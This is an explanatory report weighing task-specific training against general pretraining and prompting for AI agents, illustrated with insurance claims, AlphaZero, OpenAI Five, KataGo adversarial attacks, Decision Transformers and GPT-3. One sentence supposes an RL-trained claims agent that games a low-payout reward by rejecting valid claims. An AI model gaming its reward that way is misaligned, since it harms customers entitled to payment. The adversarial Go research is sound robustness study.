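# Task-specific training or general pretraining and prompting: which makes more useful AI agents

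## What the two routes are and how usefulness is judged

An AI agent is software that takes in information about a situation, chooses actions and carries them out to finish a job. Developers can build an agent for a particular job in two ways. They can train a system on the job itself, using records of how people did it or a score for how well the system does it. Or they can take a model that a company has already trained on very broad data and direct it to the job with written instructions. Most agents now in use combine the two, so the disagreement is over how much task training to do, for which jobs, and what a developer gives up by doing it.

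An insurance firm that wants an agent to handle claims can take either route. It can train a model on its archive of millions of old claims, each with a record of what the staff decided. Or it can give a general model a few worked claims and the firm's rulebook of contract terms, exclusions and payment schedules.

Handling an insurance claim takes some judgment. *InsClaimBench* (2026), a test of claims handling built by researchers at Fudan University and Nanjing University, gives the example of a patient who submits a medical bill for 24,000 yuan. The event fell within the contract's waiting period, which normally rules out payment, but the contract makes an exception for accidents, and this was one. The contract doesn't cover 2,000 yuan of the bill, and other compensation has already met 10,000, which leaves 12,000. The contract pays half of the first 10,000 yuan of that and all of the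 rest, so the insurer owes 7,000. If the patient had fallen ill instead, with every other fact the same, the insurer would owe nothing.

### The basic terms

A language model works by assigning probabilities. Given some text, it gives a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that might come next, and it writes by picking a likely token, adding it to the text and repeating. Its weights, usually billions of numbers, fix those probabilities. *Pretraining* is the first and longest stage of training: the developer runs the model over a very large and varied body of data, mostly text, and adjusts the weights so that the tokens that really did come next get a higher probability. With $\theta$ for the weights, $x$ for the text so far and $y$ for what follows, training lowers the average over the data of

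$$-\log P(y \mid x; \theta).$$

A *general model* is a model trained on broad data that people use for many tasks. A *specialist* is a system trained or built for one task or one narrow family of tasks.

*Fine-tuning* trains a pretrained model further on a smaller set of data or tasks, and in its commonest form it lowers the same quantity as before. For the insurer, $x$ is the text of a claim and $y$ is what the adjuster, the employee who settles it, did. Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, fine-tuned a model on a collection of about two million car-warranty claims, and they spell out what this amounts to: the training pulls the model's distribution of answers as close as possible to the distribution in the company's own records. (That includes whatever the records got wrong.)

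*Prompting* changes $x$ and leaves $\theta$ fixed. The firm puts its instructions, the rulebook and perhaps some settled claims in front of the new claim, and the model continues from there. Models can often pick up a pattern from a few such examples with no change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. It became widely known in 2020 through OpenAI's GPT-3.

*Reinforcement learning* (RL) does not require recorded answers. The model tries actions and receives a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. The developer needs only a way to score the actions, but this is harder to find in insurance than in programming, where a test suite can score code immediately. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed the developers of 20 working agents, including one that helps clinicians obtain insurance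 approval. Feedback on that agent arrives late, as financial losses or delays for patients.

Either kind of training produces a *policy*, the rule that turns what an agent observes into an action. (This report calls an insurance policy a "contract" to avoid confusion.) In modern agents the policy is a neural network, and it can be narrower than its scores suggest. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that masters one game as having learned a particular combination of observations, controls and objectives. A policy trained on one firm's insurance claims likewise learns that firm's forms, abbreviations and habits.

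The *harness* is the software around the model that feeds it observations, gives it tools and memory, and carries out its actions. Both routes need one. In the insurance-approval agent, the model completes each step, but the developers fixed the order in advance: look up the coverage, review whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identify risks.

### From all task training to none

The options lie on a spectrum. At one end is a system that has learned only its task, such as AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. The insurer's equivalent would be an untrained network that had to learn to read from claim forms alone. Next is a pretrained model that the firm fine-tunes on its archive, then a general model with the rulebook and a few examples in its prompt. At the other end is a general model with a one-line request to settle the claim.

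Few real agents are at either end of the range between the two routes. In 14 of the 20 cases that Pan and colleagues studied, the developers used off-the-shelf models and did no training. Five used fine-tuning, four of them combining the fine-tuned model with off-the-shelf ones, and one used models trained with RL. The interviews date from 2025 and over-represent the researchers' own contacts, so these proportions are a rough guide at best.

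Even the 14 are not at the zero-training end, because the companies that sell general models follow pretraining with fine-tuning and RL. A firm that only prompts therefore relies on training that another company paid for, and that training matters a good deal. Mo and colleagues gave the same formatting instructions to two small models of similar size. A version of DeepSeek-R1 produced by *distillation* (training one model to reproduce the outputs of another) followed them in 6.5% of cases, while a Qwen model with extra training in following instructions did so in 86.5%. The two models differ in other ways too, so the extra training may not account for the whole gap.

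### Ngo's distinction

In *AGI safety from first principles*, posted to the AI Alignment Forum, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2020) drew a similar contrast for AI as a whole. In what he called the task-based approach, an agent does well at its tasks because people have optimised it specifically for each one. In the generalisation-based approach, an agent can take on a new task with little or no training on it, by generalising from earlier experience. He compared the task-based approach to harnessing electricity, which is powerful and has countless uses, but people have to design a way to apply it to each of them. His examples of the generalisation-based approach were language models, which had learned to predict text and then turned out to do many other language tasks.

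Ngo expected the task-based approach to work well wherever data are plentiful, possibly well enough to automate most of the work in medicine or law. He thought generalisation would succeed first in jobs like running a company. A chief executive's decisions depend on the industry, the rivals, the government and the firm's culture, which nobody can simulate in bulk, and there are too few chief executives to learn from. In a later interview, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (Filan, 2022), he explained the difference. A system can rely on memorised rules of thumb in a narrow domain, but it has to learn more from less experience when the settings vary widely, the task runs for a long time or the data are few.

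By that reasoning, task training suits most claims handling, since the archive is huge and many claims, such as those for cracked windscreens, are much alike. But the archive contains no useful examples for a type of cover that the firm launched last month.

Ngo treated the two approaches as parts of a spectrum, partly because the division between tasks is arbitrary. AlphaZero trained against itself and then played humans, whose style is different, and this could count as one task or two. So could handling motor claims before and after a change in the contract wording. Ngo was asking where an agent's competence comes from, while the insurer is asking what to build. A fine-tuned language model learns English from pretraining and warranty practice from the archive, so it belongs partly to each of Ngo's categories, although for the insurer it is a single purchase.

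### Four measures of usefulness

*Success on the target task* is the share of cases in which the agent's result meets the standard the firm would apply to a person. The ranking of systems can depend on which result is scored. On *InsClaimBench*, six general models judged 3,780 synthetic claims. Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.6 ranked first at deciding whether to pay, with 80% right, but fifth at getting both the decision and the amount right, with 64%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was third on the decision alone and led on the combined measure with 73%. Human experts who worked through about a tenth of the case families got the decision right 97% of the time. They had the rules in front of them, while the models decided on payment without them, so a general model with the rulebook in its prompt might come closer to the experts than these results suggest.

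Mo and colleagues compared training with prompting more directly. Their models read a customer's complaint and a mechanic's diagnosis and had to state the repair in one line with a fixed format. Human annotators compared the answers with the recorded repairs for 200 claims.

| Model | In the required form | Contains a usable answer | Correct, among usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B), no format instructions | 0% | 8% | 56.0% |
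| DeepSeek-R1 (8B), prompted | 6.5% | 29.5% | 64.4% |
| Qwen-Instruct (7B), prompted | 86.5% | 97.5% | 62.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B), fine-tuned | 100% | 100% | 81.5% |

Multiplying the last two columns gives the share of cases with a usable and correct answer, which is 81.5% for the fine-tuned model and about 61% for the better of the prompted models. Training on the task clearly won, but the prompting was weak because the prompts contained only formatting instructions and the claim, with no rulebook or worked examples. One of the paper's four authors also works for the company that supplied the claims.

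The fine-tuned model also beat five commercial models on an automatic measure of similarity to the recorded repair. It passed the threshold for a good match in 79% of 1,500 cases, against 69% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 66% for the older and cheaper GPT-4o-mini, and 47% for GPT-5.2. Mo and colleagues conclude that scale does not guarantee better results on specialised insurance work. Another possible explanation is that the measure gives higher scores to answers worded like a mechanic's.

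*Robustness* is how much of that success continues when the task changes. Mechanics almost never repair a tyre with a damaged sidewall; they replace it. Of 2,953 such claims in the warranty data, four recorded a repair. The fine-tuned model proposed a repair once, the prompted Qwen model 65 times and the prompted DeepSeek model 262 times. If the insurer began to accept a new method of sidewall repair, the fine-tuned model's strong preference for replacement would become a fault, and might remain one until the firm gathered new claims and retrained it. A prompted model would need only one more sentence in its instructions.

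It is less certain that the prompted model would act on that sentence. *InsClaimBench* pairs each base claim with variants in which a few facts differ, such as the patient being ill instead of injured. Each claim also calls for three intermediate judgements, on eligibility, the cause of the loss and coverage. When the new facts should have reversed one of these judgements and the model had judged the original claim correctly, it got the changed one wrong in 29% to 40% of cases, depending on the model. The variants changed the facts rather than the rules, and neither paper tested a fine-tuned and a prompted model on the same change. On both routes, a high score on one version of a task is weak evidence about performance on the next version. Luo and colleagues make this point about games, treating strength in one game and *transfer*, the effect of training on one task on performance at another,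 as separate achievements.

*Cost* covers building the agent, running it on each case and maintaining it. Training on past claims takes a good deal of preparation. Mo and colleagues first had to remove duplicated text, correct misspellings and compile a dictionary of mechanics' shorthand. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) lists the ability to follow claims terminology and abbreviations without much manual coding as an advantage of general models. The developers whom Pan and colleagues interviewed gave maintenance as another reason to prefer prompting, since they would have to pay for fine-tuning again when the underlying model was updated. New models can also break prompted agents, and one team kept old models running for this reason. At high volume, running costs can favour fine-tuning. Most teams found the price of a leading commercial model negligible beside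 an expert's salary, but one with a very high volume of work fine-tuned an open model on hardware its company already owned. An insurer with a few hundred unusual claims a year and one with a million windscreen claims could therefore choose different routes even if the success rates were the same.

The last measure is *how closely the agent keeps to what was asked*. An agent can have a good success rate and still do poorly on this measure. In the warranty test, the fine-tuned model always kept to the required form, which is only a narrow part of following instructions but is valuable when another program has to read the output. On *InsClaimBench*, in between 48% and 67% of all claims, the payment decision was correct but at least one answer about the rules that should have settled it was wrong. (The models answered the rule questions in separate requests, so a wrong answer does not prove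 that the decision rested on it.) The best model answered 95% of individual rule questions correctly, but a claim involves about 23 of them, and it got every one right in only 37% of claims. An insurer needs correct reasons as well as a correct decision when it has to justify a refusal to a customer or a regulator.

Task training can also teach an agent the wrong behavior. If the insurer used RL and rewarded low payouts because they are easier to measure than fairness, the agent could earn a high score by rejecting valid claims.

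## The case for training on the task itself

Supporters of task training start with jobs where the score measures what the developer wants. In chess, for example, winning is the whole aim and a computer can recognise a win, whereas low payouts are a bad measure of good claims handling. They argue that when a developer can measure success this directly, it should optimise only that measure. Every training example then comes from the task, and every weight in the network is available for it. A general model uses the same weights for French grammar, tax law and recipes, and most of its training went into predicting text, which is at best a related goal. Supporters add that people and machines get good at a job by practising it, and that the data for practice often exists only in the job itself.

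### The objective and its gradient

Reinforcement learning turns "do well at the task" into a quantity that a computer can increase. One run of the task, such as a game of chess, is a sequence of states, actions and rewards, written $\tau = (s_0, a_0, r_0, s_1, a_1, r_1, \dots)$. The policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ chooses action $a$ in state $s$. The objective is the expected total reward:

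$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the runs the policy produces. In chess, every reward is zero until the end of the game, when it is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. For long tasks, developers usually multiply $r_t$ by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less.

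Training needs the gradient of $J$, which is the direction of change in the weights that raises it fastest. The probability of a run is a product of two kinds of terms: the policy's probability for each action, and the environment's probability for what happens next. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms disappear from the gradient because they don't depend on $\theta$. The result is the policy-gradient formula:

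$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, G_t\right], \qquad G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} r_k$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the change in weights that makes the chosen action more likely in that state, and $G_t$ is the total reward from that step onwards. Actions that led to high rewards therefore become more likely. Developers usually subtract from $G_t$ an estimate of the total reward expected from that state, which makes the gradient less noisy without changing its average.

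Suppose a policy chooses between two chess openings with equal probability, and the first wins 60% of its games while the second wins 40%. The reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A single game is weak evidence of which opening is better, and training will reinforce the second whenever it wins. But over 1,000 games the first opening wins about 300 and the second about 200, so training shifts the policy towards the first.

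Fine-tuning on an insurer's archive also raises the log-probability of actions, but it uses the adjuster's actions and weights them all equally, whether or not they were wise. The policy gradient weights the agent's own actions by their results, so the agent can become better than the people who did the job before it. The developer has to estimate the average from samples, though, which takes a great many runs.

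### AlphaZero

AlphaZero (2017) and OpenAI Five (2019) remain clear demonstrations of training on the task itself. Before AlphaZero, the best chess programs evaluated positions with features that human experts had designed and tuned over decades. AlphaZero replaced these with a neural network that started with random weights and was given only the rules (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

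The network takes a position $s$ and outputs a list $\mathbf{p}$ of probabilities for the possible moves and an estimate $v$ of the final result. Before each move in training, the program searches 800 lines of play from the current position. At each point in the search, it favours moves that it has tried little, that have a high probability in $\mathbf{p}$, and that have led to positions with a high $v$. It then picks a move at random, with probability proportional to how often the search tried that move. The program plays both sides until the game ends with a result $z$.

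Training then adjusts the weights to lower

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \mathbf{q}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $\mathbf{q}$ is the list of proportions in which the search tried the moves. The first term is the error in the predicted result. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and the third keeps the weights small, with $c$ setting how strongly. The program plays its next games with the updated weights, and the loop continues.

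The loop works because searching ahead usually finds better moves than the network does alone. Training the network to match the search results improves its predictions, which gives the next search a better starting point. The policy-gradient formula instead weights each move by the result, but both methods are meant to raise the expected result.

DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate training games for its program AlphaZero. It played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours and overtook Stockfish, a world-champion program, after four. After training, it won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. It also beat Elmo, the champion program in shogi (Japanese chess), by 90 games to 8 with 2 draws, and an earlier DeepMind program at Go by 60 to 40. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second and Stockfish about 70 million, so its network was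 much better at choosing which positions to examine. AlphaZero and Stockfish ran on different kinds of hardware, which makes the exact margin hard to interpret.

The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first to show that a program could be both general and strong. That is true of the learning method, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network can output only a probability for each of 4,672 possible chess moves. Luo and colleagues distinguish reusing a learning procedure from transferring a trained policy, and cite DreamerV3, which uses one training configuration for more than 150 tasks but learns a separate policy for each. This can satisfy supporters of task training because a developer can reuse the method everywhere and still get a specialist for each job.

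### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is much messier than chess. Two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base, each player controls a hero with its own abilities, and each team sees only part of the map. OpenAI's agent made about 20,000 decisions in a game of about 45 minutes. Berner, Brockman and colleagues trained it with a variant of the policy-gradient method (*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). It played the latest version of itself in 80% of games and older versions in the rest.

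A reward for winning alone would have given the agent very little information about which of its 20,000 decisions mattered. The researchers therefore added rewards for some intermediate events, such as collecting resources, and penalties for others. They also subtracted the opposing team's rewards from the agent's. They designed these rewards using their knowledge of the game and found that their first choice worked fairly well.

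The agent practiced Dota 2 for about 45,000 years of play in ten months, according to OpenAI (2019). The company had expected to need new kinds of algorithm but found that it mainly needed scale. After the agent lost to professionals in 2018, OpenAI raised its total training compute eightfold. The new version beat the old one in 99.9% of games, though they played on the latest update of Dota 2, on which the old version had not trained. In April 2019 the agent beat the world champions, Team OG, by two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, although people abandoned 3,140 of the games that OpenAI counted as wins.

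These results cover a reduced version of the game. Players normally choose from 117 heroes, but the agent supported only 17, and hand-written rules decided which items its heroes bought. OpenAI spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes. The agent played the new heroes at roughly the 95th percentile of human players, but it was improving too slowly to reach professional level with them before the match. OpenAI suspected that the network was too small or that the new heroes needed better-matched opponents or more training time, but it had not tested these explanations.

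Dota 2 also changed during the project. Restarting after every update would have taken too much compute, so the team modified the existing network more than twenty times and continued training it. Afterwards they trained a fresh agent on the final version of the game, using two months and about a fifth of the original compute. It beat the original agent in over 98% of games. That is encouraging for specialists, because much of the original compute went into working out how to train one. But the original agent had stopped improving at a lower level than the fresh one reached, so continuing to train a specialist as its job changes may leave it less skilled than one trained from scratch.

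### The argument from practice

General models are trained on a great deal of text about chess, insurance and most other work. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Reed (2026) argues that this text is a poor substitute for practice. He disputes the idea that AI systems that automate AI research will quickly become superhuman at everything else without leaving the data centre. He admits that his argument is partly a guess, but it is a good statement of the case for training on the task.

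Reed's premises are that models become good at what they practise and that, for most jobs, the public record contains descriptions, commentary and advice but not the steps of the work itself. Learning a job from this material is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary without any games. In his experience, for example, a language model can write persuasive strategy advice for the board game Dominion and still play it badly. Programming is his main exception, since the code that programmers publish is itself the work.

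Reed argues that a common reply, that future models will learn more from less data, doesn't help where there is no relevant data. He also thinks the holders of private records have more power than they realise. An insurer's archive is a good example, because it contains the insurer's actual decisions and no public website has a copy. This fits the warranty-claims test by Mo and colleagues, in which training on company records beat prompting without worked examples.

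Reed's argument also implies limits on what a specialist can learn from a simulator. Simulated practice requires a way to tell success from failure, and automatic scores can differ from real success. He points to a programming test where human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that AI graders accept. Some information doesn't exist until people act. The insurer can't simulate whether customers will buy a new type of cover, because the customers haven't decided yet.

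One commenter on the essay objected that generalisation can improve suddenly after long training, so a model might become competent at jobs it had never practised. The commenter also expected companies to collect data from the easiest industries first and build from there. Reed's evidence is mostly analogy and anecdote, so it doesn't rule out such a sudden improvement. His weaker claim, that a model learns more from records of people doing a job than from descriptions of it, is easier to accept than the claim that skill comes only from practice.

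### Rewards and simulators outside games

OpenAI acknowledged that so much experience can be impractical outside a game or simulation, but offered one encouraging exception, a robotic hand that learned to turn a block in simulation and then did so in reality. An insurer is in a worse position because, although it can replay old claims, it can't observe what would have happened if it had refused a claim that it paid. It also can't settle 44 million live claims by trial and error to learn which refusals end in court.

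Choosing the reward is another problem, because an insurer has no measure of fair settlements as clear as a count of wins in Dota. The Dota team also rewarded things other than winning, but it could check those choices by counting wins.

### The holes in KataGo

A good simulator and a correct reward still don't guarantee a reliable agent. The objective $J$ is an average over runs that the policy produces, so a situation that never comes up in training doesn't affect $J$.

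KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned by self-play in the style of AlphaZero and plays far above human level. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents specifically to beat it. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights. Each opponent started from random weights, played against a frozen copy of KataGo, and learned only from its own moves. When searching, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers began with weak early versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the opponent improved.

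The first opponent beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo used no search, by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The team blocked this with a simple rule and repeated the training. In Go, players capture stones by surrounding them. The second opponent led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

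This opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 search steps per move, where KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million steps. Training it took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Yet the opponent is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs, who easily counter its strategy. A Go expert on the team learned the ring attack from the game records and used it, without computer help, to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

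KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with such rings. The original opponent then won none of 50 games against one updated version. But after the opponent trained more, it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 steps.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others. In one, they trained KataGo over nine rounds in which an attacker learned to beat it and it learned to respond. In the other, they trained a new Go program that used a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, in case KataGo's older design caused the weakness. They then trained new attackers against each program. The table gives the results of ring attacks; the 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research institute FAR.AI.

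| Defended program | Search steps per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo with ring positions in training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same version | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo with further attack positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. One new attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 steps but only 4% at 4,096. But small variations on the ring, which barely matter to a human player, still defeated programs that had trained on earlier forms of it. Another attacker found a different weakness, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit, and beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 steps. Since changing the type of network didn't solve the problem, Tseng and colleagues suspect that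 the cause is self-play, in which a program meets only opponents with its own strength and habits.

A supporter of task training can reply that the practice was too narrow and that a wider range of opponents would fix this. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which learned the video game StarCraft II, trained in a league that included agents built to beat particular other agents. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, so a large enough collection of attacks might be enough. In their nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MADRID that may reduce the compute needed to find attacks, because it searches for situations that expose an agent's mistakes without training a new attacker each time.

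The reply is reasonable, but these Go experiments don't confirm it, and a wider range of opponents would add to the cost of a specialist. OpenAI Five's record against the public is weaker evidence than it may seem, since people had only four days to look for weaknesses and nobody trained a program to find them. The KataGo result doesn't favour general models either, because language models also fail on inputs designed to defeat them. For the insurer, it means that an agent with a high average score on past claims may still pay every claim that has a certain combination of facts, and a fraudster has good reason to look for that combination.

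## The case for training broadly and then asking

KataGo had the right objective, winning at Go, but its training was too narrow. Supporters of broad training care less about a precise objective and more about varied data. Eric Jang, then a robotics researcher at Google, made their case in the essay *Just Ask for Generalization* (2021), arguing that it may be easier to train a model on many behaviours and ask for the right one than to optimise for that one directly.

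An insurer that followed this advice would train a model on the work of good, average and careless adjusters across many kinds of insurance, with each record marked to show how well the adjuster did. It would then prompt the model for the work of a good adjuster, instead of rewarding an agent for good settlements.

### Why trial and error absorbs data slowly

Jang begins with supervised learning, training on examples that come with the right answer. Large networks can memorise huge datasets, and they often keep improving on new examples after they fit the training examples perfectly. He concludes that how well a model generalises depends mostly on how fast a developer can push varied data into it. He gives the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, which could draw a banana performing stand-up comedy even though, he assumes, it had never been given such a picture.

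He thinks RL absorbs varied data much more slowly. He imagines a robot that has to learn millions of tasks. To improve the robot's policy, RL has to estimate two averages from trials. The first is how well the policy does across all its starting situations. Estimating this takes many trials even for a single task. If the robot succeeds half the time, 1,000 trials give a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/1000}$, or 1.6 percentage points, so an improvement of two points is hard to detect. The second average is over the actions the policy might take, and the policy gradient uses it to determine which actions to reinforce. Learning from labelled examples requires neither estimate, because each example gives the right action.

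Jang estimates that RL needs more runs than supervised learning, by a factor of roughly

$$H(s_0) \cdot H(a),$$

to get an equally reliable gradient. Here $s_0$ is the starting situation, including the task, and $a$ is the action. $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of possibilities is. For equally likely possibilities, it is the logarithm of their number. A million equally likely tasks have an entropy of about 20 bits and 16 equally likely actions have 4, so the factor would be about 80. With natural logarithms it would be about 38. Jang calls the estimate "hand-wavy", and it is better evidence that variety makes RL more expensive than of how much more. He also points to OpenAI's Dota team, which needed millions of examples in each training step to bring the noise in the gradient down to an acceptable level.

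Supervised learning needs a source of correct answers, which can be hard to find. AlphaZero could copy its own search, but a robot or an insurer rarely has a comparable expert to learn from.

When plenty of old records are available, offline RL methods can learn from them without further trials. Many of these methods estimate the value of an action partly from the network's own estimate of the next state's value. Errors in these estimates can then compound, and Jang expects this to get worse with larger models and more varied tasks. His colleagues tried two such methods on large robotics problems and found them harder to get working than plain imitation of the records.

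### Learning every behaviour and asking for one

Jang's alternative is to learn

$$p(y \mid x, g),$$

the probability of an answer or action $y$ given an input $x$ and a description $g$ of the task or the result. The developer trains on many different values of $g$ with supervised learning. To use the model, the developer sets $g$ to the task they want, $g^*$. The training data need not contain $g^*$ itself, as long as it contains enough related tasks for the model to generalise.

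The choice of $g$ matters because $g$ has to separate the behaviours in the data and still make sense for a combination that nobody has recorded. Jang favours ordinary language, which can describe the task, the skill of the person doing it and the style at once. People can also add the descriptions after the behaviour is recorded. In one robotics project that he cites, researchers labelled recordings of arbitrary behaviour with what each one had accomplished, then trained a policy to reproduce the behaviour from the description. The policy could then attempt new tasks on request.

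Training broadly and then asking makes bad examples useful. According to Jang, the AlphaStar team got better results from imitating all human players, with each player's skill as an input, than from imitating only the experts' opening strategies. Developers of self-driving cars likewise model good and bad drivers together and then ask the model only for good driving.

A method called D-REX even surpasses its examples. It starts with a mediocre policy, adds varying amounts of noise to its actions, and trains a network to rank the resulting runs on the assumption that more noise makes a run worse. The network can then recognise runs that are better than any the mediocre policy produced. Similarly, an insurer's model that has learned what distinguishes good adjusters from bad ones might do better than any of them.

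### The Decision Transformer

The clearest example of Jang's recipe is a method that Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied to records of games and simulated robots. They write each run as a sequence

$$(\hat{R}_0, s_0, a_0, \hat{R}_1, s_1, a_1, \dots), \qquad \hat{R}_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} r_k,$$

where $s_t$ is the state, $a_t$ the action and $\hat{R}_t$ the return-to-go, which is the total reward from step $t$ to the end of the run. This is the $G_t$ of the policy-gradient formula, but here it is an input, like a line in a prompt.

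A transformer then learns to predict each recorded action from the recent returns-to-go, states and actions. For a choice among a fixed list of actions, training lowers

$$-\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid \hat{R}_{t-K+1}, s_{t-K+1}, a_{t-K+1}, \dots, \hat{R}_t, s_t),$$

with $K$ setting how many steps the network can look back. This is the same kind of loss as in pretraining a language model. It involves no trials, and the network learns from bad runs as well as good ones.

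To use the network, the developer enters a high target return and the current state, and the network outputs an action. If the target is 10 and the first action earns 3, the next target is 7. *A Minimalist Prompt for Zero-Shot Policy Learning* (2024) describes this falling number as a way to give the network its distance from the original target.

Chen and colleagues report that this approach matched or beat leading offline RL methods on Atari games, simulated robots and a task where the agent must find a key and later use it on a door. Later researchers changed what goes in the request. *DT-JEPA* (2026) lists Prompt-DT, which replaces the description of a task with short demonstrations, and Generalized DT, which lets the user request a future state instead of a return.

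### Asking for a lucky outcome

The method has a serious flaw when results depend partly on luck. Suppose action A always pays 1, while action B pays 10 with probability 0.05 and otherwise pays nothing. B's average is $0.05 \times 10 = 0.5$, so A is twice as good. If the records contain both actions equally often, a perfectly trained Decision Transformer that receives a request for 10 chooses B with probability

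$$P(B \mid R = 10) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.5}{0 \times 0.5 + 0.05 \times 0.5} = 1.$$

Every record with a return of 10 contains B, so the network always picks B and earns 0.5 on average. The network has correctly learned what people did before they got 10, but the developer needed to know which action works best.

Insurance outcomes often depend on this kind of luck. Suppose that paying a doubtful claim costs 7,000 yuan, while refusing it costs nothing unless the customer sues, which happens one time in five and costs 60,000. Refusing costs 12,000 on average, more than paying. But the insurer refused every claim in the archive that cost nothing, so a model asked for the cheapest outcome will refuse.

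In the example with A and B, a request for 1 would produce the right action. A developer who doesn't know the best achievable average has no reason to choose that number, though, and even the right number can fail. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, describe a game with one safe action that always pays 1 and two gambles. One of the gambles sometimes pays 1 but loses 2.5 on average. Among the records with a reward of 1, two thirds contain the safe action and one third contain this gamble. A network that imitates those records therefore earns

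$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) \approx -0.17,$$

however much data it trains on.

Paster and colleagues prove that a policy trained in this way can consistently reach a requested outcome only if the outcome carries no information about how chance events turned out, beyond what the actions already reveal. A return of 10 fails this condition because B wins 5% of the time in the full records but 100% of the time in the records that ended with 10. Most standard tests for offline RL, including Atari and simulated robots, have little or no randomness, so Chen and colleagues' good results could not have revealed the problem.

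Paster and colleagues propose a fix, ESPER, that changes the number in the request. It sorts the runs into groups so that knowing a run's group doesn't help to predict chance events. It then labels every run with the average return of its group and trains the policy on those labels. In the example, every A run gets the label 1, and every B run, including the lucky ones, gets 0.5. The highest label the developer can ask for is then 1, and the policy responds to it by choosing A.

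The table compares ESPER with the Decision Transformer and CQL, an offline RL method that estimates the value of each action. It gives the best average score each method reached, out of a possible 1.0, on the gambling game and a simplified version of the sliding-tile puzzle 2048.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

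Giving the Decision Transformer twenty times as much data didn't improve its results. CQL beat it on both tasks, which counts against Jang's preference for imitation over value estimates, at least in tasks where luck matters. ESPER also lacks some of the simplicity that attracted Jang. It needs a model that predicts the environment well, and two of its parts train against each other, which can be unstable.

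The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names a different problem, stitching, as the method's central limitation. One record may start well and end badly, and another may do the reverse. An agent should be able to combine the two good halves, but no record shows the high return this would earn, so a request for that return goes beyond the data. The variants QDT and Elastic DT address this problem.

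Both problems also occur outside Decision Transformers. A language model instructed to trade like someone who doubled their money in a year may well recommend gambling, because many people who did so were gamblers.

### GPT-3 and the dispute over it

OpenAI had already tested this approach on a large scale before Jang wrote. Its GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, 117 times as many as GPT-2, and was trained only to predict the next token in text, mostly from the internet. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) compares it with fine-tuned models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight tests of language understanding. GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of each task, while BERT-Large, an older and far smaller model from Google, was fine-tuned on 125,000 examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four of the tests.

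| Test | Best fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned BERT-Large | GPT-3, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiC (does a word have the same sense in two sentences?) | 76.1 | 69.6 | 49.4 |
| WSC (what does a pronoun refer to?) | 93.8 | 64.6 | 80.1 |
| MultiRC (questions with several right answers) | 62.3 | 24.1 | 30.5 |
| ReCoRD (which name is missing from a news summary?) | 92.5 | 71.3 | 90.2 |

GPT-3 beat BERT-Large on four of the eight tests, and it needed fewer than eight examples per task to beat BERT-Large's overall score. But it did no better than guessing on WiC, and the best fine-tuned models still scored higher overall. One of them, T5, had 11 billion weights, about a sixteenth as many as GPT-3.

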